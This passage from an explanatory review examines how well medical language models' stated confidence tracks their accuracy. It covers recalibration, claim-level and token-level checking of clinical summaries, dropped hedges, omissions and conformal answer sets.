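Larger medical studies of earlier models were much less encouraging. Omar and colleagues tested 12 models, all from 2024 or before, on 1,965 multiple-choice questions in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and surgery. The questions were 655 original exam questions and two GPT-4 rewordings of each, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

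Omar and colleagues report that mean confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points between right and wrong answers. Their detailed results are a little more varied than this. Llama-3-70B had a gap of 5.9 points, and four models were more confident when they were wrong, although only Qwen2-7B's difference was statistically significant. Five of the 12 models illustrate the range:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
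|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Gemini | 59% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 58% | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

If GPT-4o's scores followed bell curves with the spreads reported in the study, its gap would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60. This falls within the range of 0.51 to 0.70 that Bentegeac and colleagues found for stated confidence on US licensing questions.

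Less accurate models tended to state higher confidence, with a correlation of −0.40. Omar and colleagues conclude that the confidence of better models matches their accuracy more closely overall. This is true of the averages, but averages don't show whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. Qwen2-72B's confidence averaged 57.7% and its accuracy was 57.8%, but its confidence was only two points lower on wrong answers than on right ones, so a doctor could not have used it to choose which answers to check.

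The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers is also small outside exams. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested whether models could spot a blocked heart artery on an electrocardiogram. Gemini's mean confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. ChatGPT's was 75.1% when it was right and 72.7% when it was wrong.

### Confidence as a consultation unfolds

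Patients mention facts over several minutes rather than all at once, as an exam question does. Ren and colleagues imitated this by revealing each case in six stages, from a single exchange or sentence to the full case. They used 171 synthetic consultations, 231 consultations based on real dialogues and 181 exam cases. At each stage, they asked Llama-3.1 or GPT-4.1 for a diagnosis without providing a list of options.

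When the researchers simply asked GPT-4.1 to state its confidence as a number, that number had a correlation of at least 0.98 with its accuracy on all three sources. The calculation seems to compare six pairs of averages, one for each stage, so the correlation means that average confidence and average accuracy both rise as the model receives more information about the patients. The best of the stated-confidence methods had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.68 for telling right diagnoses from wrong ones.

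Even so, stated confidence ranked diagnoses better than token probabilities or agreement between samples did on both sets of consultations. On the exam cases, it did worse than both when the model was Llama-3.1, and worse than agreement between samples when the model was GPT-4.1. A method that does best on exam questions may therefore be the wrong choice for consultations.

Stated confidence was also unstable. The researchers added reworded copies of one or two exchanges to the end of a consultation, which gave the model more text but no new facts. Across repeated versions of the same case, Llama-3.1's stated confidence typically varied by about 48% of its average value, compared with 24% for agreement between samples and 15% for average token probability.

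Ren and colleagues propose MedConf, a method that gives the model evidence on which to base its stated confidence. After the model names a diagnosis, the software retrieves medical texts about that disease. The model turns these into a list of expected symptoms, marks each one as supported by what the patient has said, contradicted by it or missing from it, and states a confidence based on the list. In their example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. Its confidence is only 30 because several decisive symptoms are still missing.

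MedConf's AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, higher than the best existing method's on every combination of model and source. In simulated consultations, where the software kept asking questions until confidence passed a threshold, MedConf and plain stated confidence both led to the right diagnosis 36% of the time, but MedConf took about 18 utterances compared with about 25 for plain stated confidence. The researchers tested their own method on their own benchmark, so the gains need confirmation elsewhere. MedConf's list of missing symptoms may be more useful to a doctor than its confidence score, because the list suggests what to ask next.

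### Combining stated confidence with agreement

Stated confidence and agreement between samples fail in different ways, so combining them could work better than using either alone. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society. Each of four models answered every case 20 times at a temperature of 1 and stated its confidence each time.

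Their hybrid score multiplies the share of samples that chose an option by the average confidence stated with it:

$$\text{score}(o) = \frac{n_o}{N} \times \bar{c}_o$$

Here $n_o$ is the number of samples in which the model chose option $o$, $N$ is the total number of samples and $\bar{c}_o$ is the mean stated confidence for that option. If the model chooses A in 12 of 20 samples with a mean confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80 = 48. If it chooses B in the other eight with a mean of 90%, B scores 0.4 × 90 = 36. The software reports A with a confidence of 48%.

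In the results below, stated confidence comes from the first sample alone, and agreement is the share of samples with the most common answer.

| Model | Accuracy, first answer | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, hybrid | ECE, stated | ECE, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
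| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The hybrid had the highest AUROC for three of the four models, but for Claude the first stated number did slightly better. With only 94 cases, most of these differences are well within the margin of error. The clear exception is Gemini, whose first stated number was close to useless but whose agreement was informative. Han and colleagues also devised the hybrid after collecting the data and tested it on the same cases, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

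Calibration improves partly because the hybrid multiplies two numbers that are at most 1. The product can't exceed either number, so the hybrid lowers every model's confidence. This helps when models are overconfident, as these were, but it would hurt an underconfident model, such as GPT-4.1-nano in the diagnostic test.

The hybrid also loses the main advantage of stated confidence, its speed. One GPT-5 answer took 71 seconds on average, and 20 answers took about 29 minutes in total. Han and colleagues found that about ten samples were enough for stable results.

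### Are newer models better calibrated?

On general questions, newer models are mostly better at stating their confidence. ConfidenceBench has 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that only someone who was there could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. It uses the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% every time scores 0.1875. Anthropic's Claude Opus improved from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6, and Google's Gemini Pro improved from 0.213 in version 2.5 to 0.103 in 3.1. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

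Newer models are not always better calibrated, however. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller recent model, had the worst score of all 15 models, 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that larger models were consistently better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, which matters to hospitals considering a cheaper version.

Evidence from medicine is similar. *Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models under Medical Predictions* (2026), an abstract presented at the American Medical Informatics Association's November symposium, reports that calibration on medical predictions improves as models evolve, but gives no figures. Boie and colleagues tested six models on 2,000 undergraduate-level medical exam questions. The expected calibration error was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5, about half the 0.127 for the older GPT-4o.

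A model can achieve an ECE this low even if its stated confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The six models answered between 85% and 91% of the questions correctly, so a model that wrote "90" under every answer would have been almost perfectly calibrated. As models' accuracy rises towards their already high stated confidence, ECE falls even if that confidence becomes no more informative. Boie and colleagues do not report an AUROC, so their results cannot rule this out. On the harder ultrasound cases, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two studies used different prompts and questions, but the higher ECE is what one would expect if confidence stays high while accuracy drops.

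Results for models of late 2025 and 2026 on harder clinical material are mixed:

- **Skin photographs.** *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash stated nearly the same confidence on every case. When Gemini gave its top rating, it agreed with the dermatologists 67% of the time. The confidence of either model hardly varied with how unsure the dermatologists were.
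- **Blistering diseases of the mouth.** In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.7 had an ECE of 0.25 and Gemini Pro 3 had 0.08. Their Brier scores were nearly equal, so Claude must have made up for its poor calibration with higher accuracy or better ranking.
- **GPT-5 on two tasks.** Its stated confidence had no significant link to accuracy in *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*. In *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making*, which covered patients with hip impingement, the link was strongly positive.

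More reasoning doesn't reliably make a model's stated confidence more accurate either. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence before and after solving general problems. On logic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more overconfident afterward. Its ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.47 and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. A long chain of clinical reasoning could have the same effect, though the study did not test medical questions.

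The 5-point gaps in the 12-model benchmark should therefore not be taken to describe current models. But a hospital has no good reason to assume that a newer model with a stated confidence of 90% will be right 90% of the time on the hospital's patients.

### Correcting the numbers with past cases

A hospital can test what a model's "90%" means by marking past answers, and then convert future scores accordingly. This is recalibration. One common method, Platt scaling, turns a stated confidence $p$ into a corrected confidence $q$:

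$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Software chooses the constants $a$ and $b$ that make the right and wrong results seen in past answers most probable. In the earlier example, the department found that answers with a stated confidence of 90% were right 70% of the time, and those at 60% were right 60% of the time, which gives $a \approx 0.25$ and $b \approx 0.31$. The formula then turns 90% into 70%, leaves 60% unchanged, and turns 80% into 66%. A stated confidence of 100% would make $z$ infinite, so the software has to cap the stated confidence first, for instance at 99%.

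Temperature scaling fits only one constant, $T$, by setting $b$ to zero and $a$ to $1/T$. With several options and access to the logits, it uses the same formula as the temperature setting for sampling, but the software picks $T$ to fit past results and changes only the reported confidence, not the answer. In the two-outcome formula, a $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 50%. In the department's case, correcting the 90% scores would push the 60% scores below the true accuracy of those answers. Platt scaling can fit both, but needs more data to do so reliably.

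The data must be expert-marked answers from the same model, using the same prompt, to the kind of question the hospital will ask. For a single level of stated confidence, estimating an accuracy of about 70% to within 5 points takes roughly 320 marked answers. Errors are also scarce, since a model that is right 91% of the time makes only about 90 mistakes in 1,000 answers.

Recalibration also cannot separate cases that have the same original score, which is why Kumaran left the stated numbers uncorrected. If a model gives a confidence of 90 on almost every X-ray, the best possible correction replaces 90 with the model's average accuracy on those X-rays, and almost every patient still gets the same number.

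The correction fails when the cases change, because it is based on how often a given score was right in the past. Suppose a clinic collects its marked answers in January, when influenza is common. The model answers "influenza, 90%" for most patients with a fever and cough and is right 80% of the time, so the clinic's software displays 80% instead. In July, the model gives the same answer for patients with the same symptoms, but only 30% of them have influenza. The software still displays 80%, and this figure looks more trustworthy because it has been corrected.

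A change of specialty can have a similar effect. Averaged over the six models that Boie and colleagues tested, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. A single correction fitted to all specialties would be too weak for preventive medicine and might be too strong for skin. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study on improving stated confidence in two small models that answer questions about medical images, warns that calibration may also vary with the patient population and the type of scan. A new model version or a reworded prompt can shift the scores too, so a hospital needs newly marked cases after each change and regular checks even when nothing obvious has changed.

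### What "possible" and "likely" mean

Hedging words are harder to correct because they have no fixed numerical meaning. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that one person may read "likely" as a chance of at least 50% and another as at least 75%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 33 studies of how the public reads such words. Across studies, the average reading ranged from 7% to 21% for "rare" and from 34% to 71% for "common". Clinicians may read these words more consistently than the public, but they also use them in letters and reports that patients read.

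An organisation can define its probability words in a table, as the UN's climate panel does. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites experiments in which readers' interpretations often differed from that table, and showing readers the table made their interpretations only slightly more consistent. Some readers ranked the words in a different order from the one intended. Printing the number next to the word avoids this problem, provided the number is reliable.

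When an LLM hedges, the reason is unclear. The model may write "possible pneumonia" because the findings are weak, or because radiology reports in its training text often use that phrase. It can also be unclear which claims a hedge covers. In "this is likely a pulmonary embolism; start the anticoagulant at 5 mg twice daily", the word "likely" applies to the diagnosis and not the dose, although the model's confidence in the dose may have been lower.

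A blanket disclaimer, such as a line under every reply saying that AI can make mistakes, appears with right and wrong answers alike. As a confidence score, it therefore separates them no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). It may remind a doctor that errors happen, but it doesn't help her decide which answers to check.

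## Finding the doubtful statements inside a long text

A discharge summary, the account a hospital writes when a patient leaves, can contain 30 claims. If each had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the summary would be error-free only about 55% of the time. A score of 55% would be accurate, but it would not help the doctor find any errors. If the hospital discarded every summary that scored below 90%, it would lose a great deal of correct text.

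LLMs can grade whole summaries quite well. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a test in which a small OpenAI model rated summaries of patient records on nine qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness. Its ratings agreed strongly with those of clinicians (an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect), and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for a clinician. Such grades help a hospital compare two products, but a doctor reading a highly rated summary still has to find any errors in it, such as an invented drug. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, flags single sentences, so it can keep drafts that a rule for whole documents would discard.

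### Checking one claim at a time

Suppose a model writes four sentences about the woman who became breathless after her hip replacement:

*The patient is a 71-year-old woman who had a hip replacement. On the fourth day she became breathless, and a CT scan showed a pulmonary embolism. At home she takes aspirin and metformin. She has started apixaban and will see her doctor in two weeks.*

A model may write that a patient takes metformin, a diabetes drug, when the patient's record doesn't mention it. Claim-level checking splits the model's text into individual claims, tests each one against the record and reports which ones the record supports.

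| Claim | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She is a 71-year-old woman | Admission note | Supported |
| She had a hip replacement | Surgeon's note | Supported |
| She became breathless on day four | Nursing note | Supported |
| A CT scan showed a pulmonary embolism | Radiology report | Supported |
| She takes aspirin at home | Medication list | Supported |
| She takes metformin at home | No mention of metformin or diabetes | Not in the record |
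| She has started apixaban | Drug chart | Supported |
| She will see her doctor in two weeks | Discharge plan | Supported |

The summary scores seven out of eight, or 88%, but the doctor mainly needs to see the sixth row. Software that checked whole sentences would have to give a single rating to "At home she takes aspirin and metformin", even though only half of that sentence is right.

In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on real records. Their software uses an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to split both the summary and the patient's notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves the most relevant statements from the notes (50 in the best set-ups). The model then labels the summary's statement as supported, not supported (the notes contradict it or back only part of it) or not addressed, and gives a reason. One summary said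 that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The model rejected this claim because the nursing notes recorded that staff had inserted the tube for a procedure.

The researchers used 100 patients with intensive care records. For each patient they had the doctor's account of the hospital stay and another written by Llama. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling about 13,000 statements, with three clinicians for each, and the majority verdict became the reference. These are the results for the Llama summaries:

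| Unit | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports 93.2% agreement for the version later published in *NEJM AI*. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but they compare its result on sentences with the clinicians' result on single claims. A majority verdict is also easier to agree with than one person's because it contains less random error. If there were only two possible verdicts and clinicians made independent mistakes, their agreement with each other would imply that each was right about 94% of the time on single claims and 92% on sentences. By that rough estimate, VeriFact is about as good as a clinician on sentences and somewhat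 worse on single claims.

Most statements in the Llama summaries were supported, and clinicians seldom disagreed about those. When at least one clinician labelled a claim "not supported", agreement fell to 34%. Any two-to-one split among three people gives 33% agreement, so the clinicians must rarely have rejected a claim unanimously. Their labels are therefore least reliable as a reference for the claims the software is supposed to catch.

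VeriFact also tended to choose "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". The difference matters to a doctor because a statement that the notes don't address may be something a colleague learned at the bedside. Even after the researchers merged these two verdicts, agreement on single claims was only 79% for the doctors' own summaries, which drew on information missing from the available notes. The researchers expect a similar drop when a doctor edits an LLM's draft. Splitting the text into claims can also introduce mistakes. The model extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes from a sentence that listed several tests and conditions.

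Checking a text against its source also cannot catch errors in the source. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products that write notes from conversations between doctors and patients. In simulated consultations containing 20 interpreting errors, one product carried 11 into its notes and the other 12. Software that compared those notes with the interpreter's words would not have caught these errors.

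### Checking an answer against its sources

A general question, such as how much apixaban to give for a pulmonary embolism, isn't about a particular patient, so software has to check the answer against medical literature instead of a patient record. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a method that writes an answer from retrieved passages, splits it into individual statements, and labels each one true or false using newly retrieved passages. It rewrites and rechecks the false statements for up to three rounds, then rebuilds the answer. The final answer may well be more accurate, but a doctor who sees only that text can't tell which statements were first labeled false. The software would have to show this history for the doctor to use it as a sign of uncertainty.

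Models can check claims quickly. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) found that a model finished the checking in 42 seconds, while a clinical expert took 18 minutes. The two agreed on 86% of claims and disagreed on about one in seven.

A model can generate a citation without checking that the source supports the sentence. Suppose an answer recommends a dose of apixaban and cites a trial. The citation supports the recommendation only if the trial exists, used that dose for that condition, covered this kind of patient, and has not been overturned by newer evidence. For example, a trial that excluded people with severe kidney disease does not support the dose for someone who has it. Software can easily confirm that a source exists, and retrieval largely guarantees it by supplying real documents. To check the other requirements,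 a person or another model has to read the source.

Models may cite sources that don't exist, as the unverifiable citations in the orthodontic study suggest. It is harder to measure how often a real source supports the claim attached to it, because experts disagree about what counts as support. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, experts judged whether facts in summaries of cancer research were faithful to the original title and abstract. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with one another was only 0.36 to 0.43. A panel of five LLMs agreed best with the experts, at 0.67, when it accepted a fact only if at least four of the models did. The experts only had to read a title and abstract, but a doctor may have to find the relevant paragraph in a cited guideline, which can run to a hundred pages, before she can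 judge whether it supports the claim.

Checking a citation is more useful for warning a doctor about a statement than for reassuring her. She has good reason to distrust a sentence if the cited source doesn't contain the claim, but even when it does, she still has to decide whether the claim applies to her patient.

### Scoring each word against the record

Claim-level checking relies on a model's verdict about each statement, while another approach uses token probabilities. Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, feed a finished summary through an open model twice, once with the hospital's notes on the patient's stay and once without them. The model writes nothing new, and the software records the probability it gives to each token in the summary. If the notes support a word, its probability should be higher when the model has them.

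One way to express the change is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}_i = \log p(t_i \mid \text{notes}, t_{<i}) - \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $t_{<i}$ is the part of the summary before it. With invented probabilities for the sentence about the woman's drugs, and treating each drug name as one token, natural logarithms give:

| Token | Probability with notes | Probability without notes | PMI |
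|---|---|---|---|
| aspirin | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.48 |
| and | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| metformin | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.22 |

The notes make "aspirin" twelve times as likely and "metformin" slightly less likely. But they also barely change the probability of "and", which is not an error, so a pointwise mutual information (PMI) near zero is not enough to mark a word as doubtful.

Xiao and colleagues therefore combine such differences with many other measurements, up to 454 per token for the smaller models and 886 for the largest. These include how much of the model's attention goes to the notes, how its internal numbers change from layer to layer, and how probable the neighbouring tokens are. A classifier then learns from expert-marked summaries which combinations indicate unsupported text. The most useful single measurement was how much the notes shift a summary measure of the model's raw scores across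 its vocabulary. The average probability of nearby tokens came second, which makes sense because an unsupported phrase usually spans several tokens.

The researchers used two sets of 100 discharge summaries in which two medical experts had marked every unsupported passage. These passages made up 7.3% of the tokens in the set written by doctors and 2.05% in the set written by an LLM, which had just over one such passage per summary. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the notes left out, so their higher share doesn't mean that they invented more.

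Unsupported tokens are so rare here that AUROC can be high even when most flagged tokens are supported. Xiao and colleagues therefore rely on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported tokens that the method flags. AUPRC summarises the trade-off between them over all cut-offs. A perfect method scores 1, while random flagging scores about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the LLM's. The researchers compared Reverse Probing with eight existing methods, which they adapted to the task. One was semantic entropy, for which they had the model explain each sentence ten times.

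| Model reading the summary | Doctor-written: best existing method | Doctor-written: Reverse Probing | LLM-written: best existing method | LLM-written: Reverse Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
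| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Reverse Probing scored 2.9 to 6.6 times as high as the best existing method on the doctors' summaries, but only about 1.1 to 2.1 times as high on the LLM's. The second range is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to check LLM drafts. It is imprecise, because the researchers tested on a fifth of the summaries, and 20 LLM-written summaries would contain only about 23 unsupported passages. The comparison also favours Reverse Probing because it learned from the experts' marks, while most of the other methods had no such examples.

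The highlighting would still be only a rough guide for a doctor. With OpenBioLLM-8B on LLM-written summaries, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.31. If precision and recall were equal, about seven in ten highlighted tokens would in fact be supported, and about seven in ten unsupported tokens would not be highlighted.

Reverse Probing has a clearer advantage in speed. It processed 100 summaries in 17 minutes on one Nvidia B200 chip, including the time to train and test the classifier, while the methods based on repeated sampling took seven to eight hours. It also works regardless of which model wrote the summary, so a hospital could use a small open model to check text from a closed chatbot whose token probabilities the hospital cannot see. The smaller models in the study did better than the large ones.

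### When "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia"

Sometimes a clinician has already expressed doubt in the source text. A radiologist who writes "possible pneumonia" is reporting how strong the evidence is, and the next doctor may order another test. If a summary shortens this to "pneumonia", that doctor may start treatment instead.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,200 documents, 200 each of six types, including radiology findings, pathology reports and discharge diagnoses. Using word lists and a medical dictionary rather than an LLM, their software found 9,184 pairs of a condition and a phrase that expresses how certain it is. It sorted the pairs into five levels:

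- certainly absent ("no evidence of")
- probable ("likely")
- possible ("cannot exclude")
- indeterminate ("unclear")
- merely under investigation ("rule out")

Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, then rewrote each document at temperature zero, once as a handover summary for another clinician and once in plain language for the patient. Each model did both tasks with a basic prompt and with a guarded prompt, which included an instruction not to turn hedged statements into definite ones.

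With the basic prompt, only 33% to 55% of the conditions appeared in the new text at all. A summary has to leave things out, so this is not necessarily a fault. Among the conditions that did appear, the results were:

| Model and task | Certainty level kept, basic prompt | Certainty level kept, guarded prompt | Stated as definite, basic prompt | Stated as definite, guarded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
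| Claude, summary | 43% | 63% | 42% | 25% |
| Gemini, summary | 46% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| gpt-oss, summary | 44% | 56% | 38% | 29% |
| Claude, patient version | 34% | 43% | 45% | 40% |
| Gemini, patient version | 39% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| gpt-oss, patient version | 38% | 48% | 43% | 34% |

The models removed doubt more often than they added it. They added doubt to at most 2.2% of the conditions they kept, but with the basic prompt they removed it entirely from about two in five. The patient versions were worse than the summaries, and patients are the readers least able to check the evidence behind a definite statement.

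The models seem to lose hedges even though they can usually recognise them. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 500 short extracts and asked for the level of certainty, it chose correctly 78% of the time. It was best at recognising absent conditions and worst at recognising "possible" ones. A hospital should use a guarded prompt because it takes almost no effort to add, but even the best result left more than a third of the retained conditions at the wrong level of certainty.

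The exact percentages have some limitations. About a third of the pairs are plain negations such as "no pneumonia", so the averages don't show how often models preserve real expressions of doubt. If models preserve negations more reliably, the rate for real expressions of doubt is lower than the average. The labels also contain errors. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample of 891 pairs to be correct, and the word "possible" appears in the lists for two levels. In the patient versions, the software may also have missed some conditions that the model described in everyday words.

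Methods that look for invented content can easily miss a dropped hedge. A claim-level checker catches it only if the judge treats "she has pneumonia" as a stronger claim than "possible pneumonia". VeriFact's rules require this because they count a partly supported statement as unsupported. Token-level scoring is harder to use here because the notes make the word "pneumonia" more likely whether or not "possible" comes before it, and the missing "possible" has no token to score. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning between two texts, scored the rewritten documents at 82% to 86%, so it did not expose the problem.

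### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the woman's record also lists a severe penicillin allergy. If the model removed metformin from its four sentences, every remaining claim would be correct, and a claim-level checker would give the summary 100%. A doctor reading the summary still would not learn about the allergy. Scoring the written claims cannot reveal an omission, so the check has to start from the record and look for what the summary left out.

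Omissions are generally more common than inventions in generated notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors review 450 notes that an LLM had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. The doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and judged that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. These percentages understate the difference, because the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes. On average, each note had about 0.4 invented sentences and 3.8 omitted ones. The doctors judged 44% of the inventions to be serious, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 17% of the omissions. There were still more than three times as many serious omissions (286)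 as serious inventions (84).

The rates depended heavily on how the researchers used the model. In one set of 25 notes, a revised prompt reduced serious omissions from 24 to 10. When they had the model extract a list of facts before writing, serious inventions rose from 4 to 25 and serious omissions from 24 to 47.

Doctors who use these tools in practice report a similar order. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which software drafted notes from recorded visits. Physicians assessed 356 drafts of their own visits and found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. They also found that 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if left in place. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and assessed only about 5% of the pilot's drafts, so the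 rates may not be typical. In a separate sample of 960 notes, 15% went into the record unedited.

Notes written by people are also imperfect as a standard. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human-written notes contain at least one error and four omissions on average. By that estimate, the LLM notes in their study left out about as much. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* compared LLM-written and physician-written accounts of hospital stays. The LLM's accounts were at least as complete and needed less editing, but they contained more fabricated content.

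To find omissions, software first has to decide which facts in a long record belong in the summary. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) bases this decision on summaries that doctors wrote before LLMs were common. For 5,000 hospital admissions with 2.9 million sentences of notes, GPT-5-mini labeled whether the doctor's summary reflected each sentence. A smaller model then learned to predict which sentences a doctor would include. For a new patient, this model picks the 100 most important sentences, an LLM checks whether the draft summary covers each one, and the doctor sees any that are missing. In the woman's case, the missing sentences should include the one about the allergy.

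Lin and colleagues tested OmitEHR on 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each summary. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.8. When an LLM judged importance instead, these averages were 3.3 and 0.7. OmitEHR took less than 20 seconds per summary and cost at most 13 cents.

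On average, the clinicians agreed that nearly three candidate sentences per summary were omissions. This suggests that such gaps are routine, but the clinicians may have been too ready to agree. The researchers did not mix in any sentences that the draft already covered or that were clearly unimportant, so we don't know how often the clinicians would have called those omissions too. The clinicians also saw a short LLM-written explanation with each candidate, which may have influenced them.

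The study also cannot show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because counting them would have required the clinicians to read every record in full. OmitEHR may be least reliable for facts that doctors tend to leave out, since it learned what matters from their summaries.

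## Answer sets, abstention and requests for missing information

Software can apply a rule to a model's confidence score instead of leaving a doctor to interpret the score or a highlighted sentence. Depending on the score, the software can show several possible answers, pass the case to a person, or request a missing detail.

### Building a set of answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers designed to contain the right one at a chosen average rate, such as 90%. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it over several decades. It works with almost any confidence score, but it needs past cases with known answers.

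Testoni and Calixto applied it to their exam questions, which have four options each, in these steps:

1. Set aside questions with known answers as calibration cases.
2. Have the model answer each one 20 times, and score the case as one minus the share of answers that chose the right option. If 17 of 20 answers correctly name the organ that produces insulin, the score is 0.15. A high score means that the model seldom chose the right option.
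3. Sort the scores and choose a threshold that about 90% of them do not exceed.
4. For a new question, sample 20 answers again, score every option in the same way, and return all the options that score at or below the threshold.

For $N$ calibration cases and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, with

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a 90% target, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

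Suppose that score is 0.75. For the woman who became breathless after her hip replacement, 12 of 20 answers name pulmonary embolism, 6 pneumonia and 2 heart failure. These diagnoses score 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, so the software returns pulmonary embolism and pneumonia. If 19 answers had named pulmonary embolism, it would have returned that diagnosis alone.

The 90% comes from a simple counting argument. In a new case, the right answer has some score, which nobody knows yet. If the new case is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, this score is equally likely to fall into any of 100 positions: below all the old scores, between any two neighbours, or above them all. In 90 of those positions it is no higher than the 90th smallest, and the set contains the right answer. In symbols, for a new patient with features $X$, right answer $Y$ and answer set $C(X)$,

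$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The argument holds even for a poor model, which gets a high threshold and returns large sets. It also holds when there are few cases. With fewer than nine cases and a 90% target, $k$ is larger than $N$. As *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the threshold is then infinite, so the set contains every possible answer, which meets the target but is useless to a doctor.

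### What the 90% covers

The guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose four-fifths of a hospital's questions concern cardiology and the rest dermatology. If the sets contain the right answer for 95% of the cardiology questions but only 70% of the dermatology questions, the average is still 90%. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* shows this happening with general questions about inventions and landmarks, where the standard method reached its target over the two categories together but not within each. The paper's own method, which adapts the threshold to the input, came much closer. No method can guarantee 90% for each patient without assumptions about the data, a result that *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* credits to Vovk and other statisticians.

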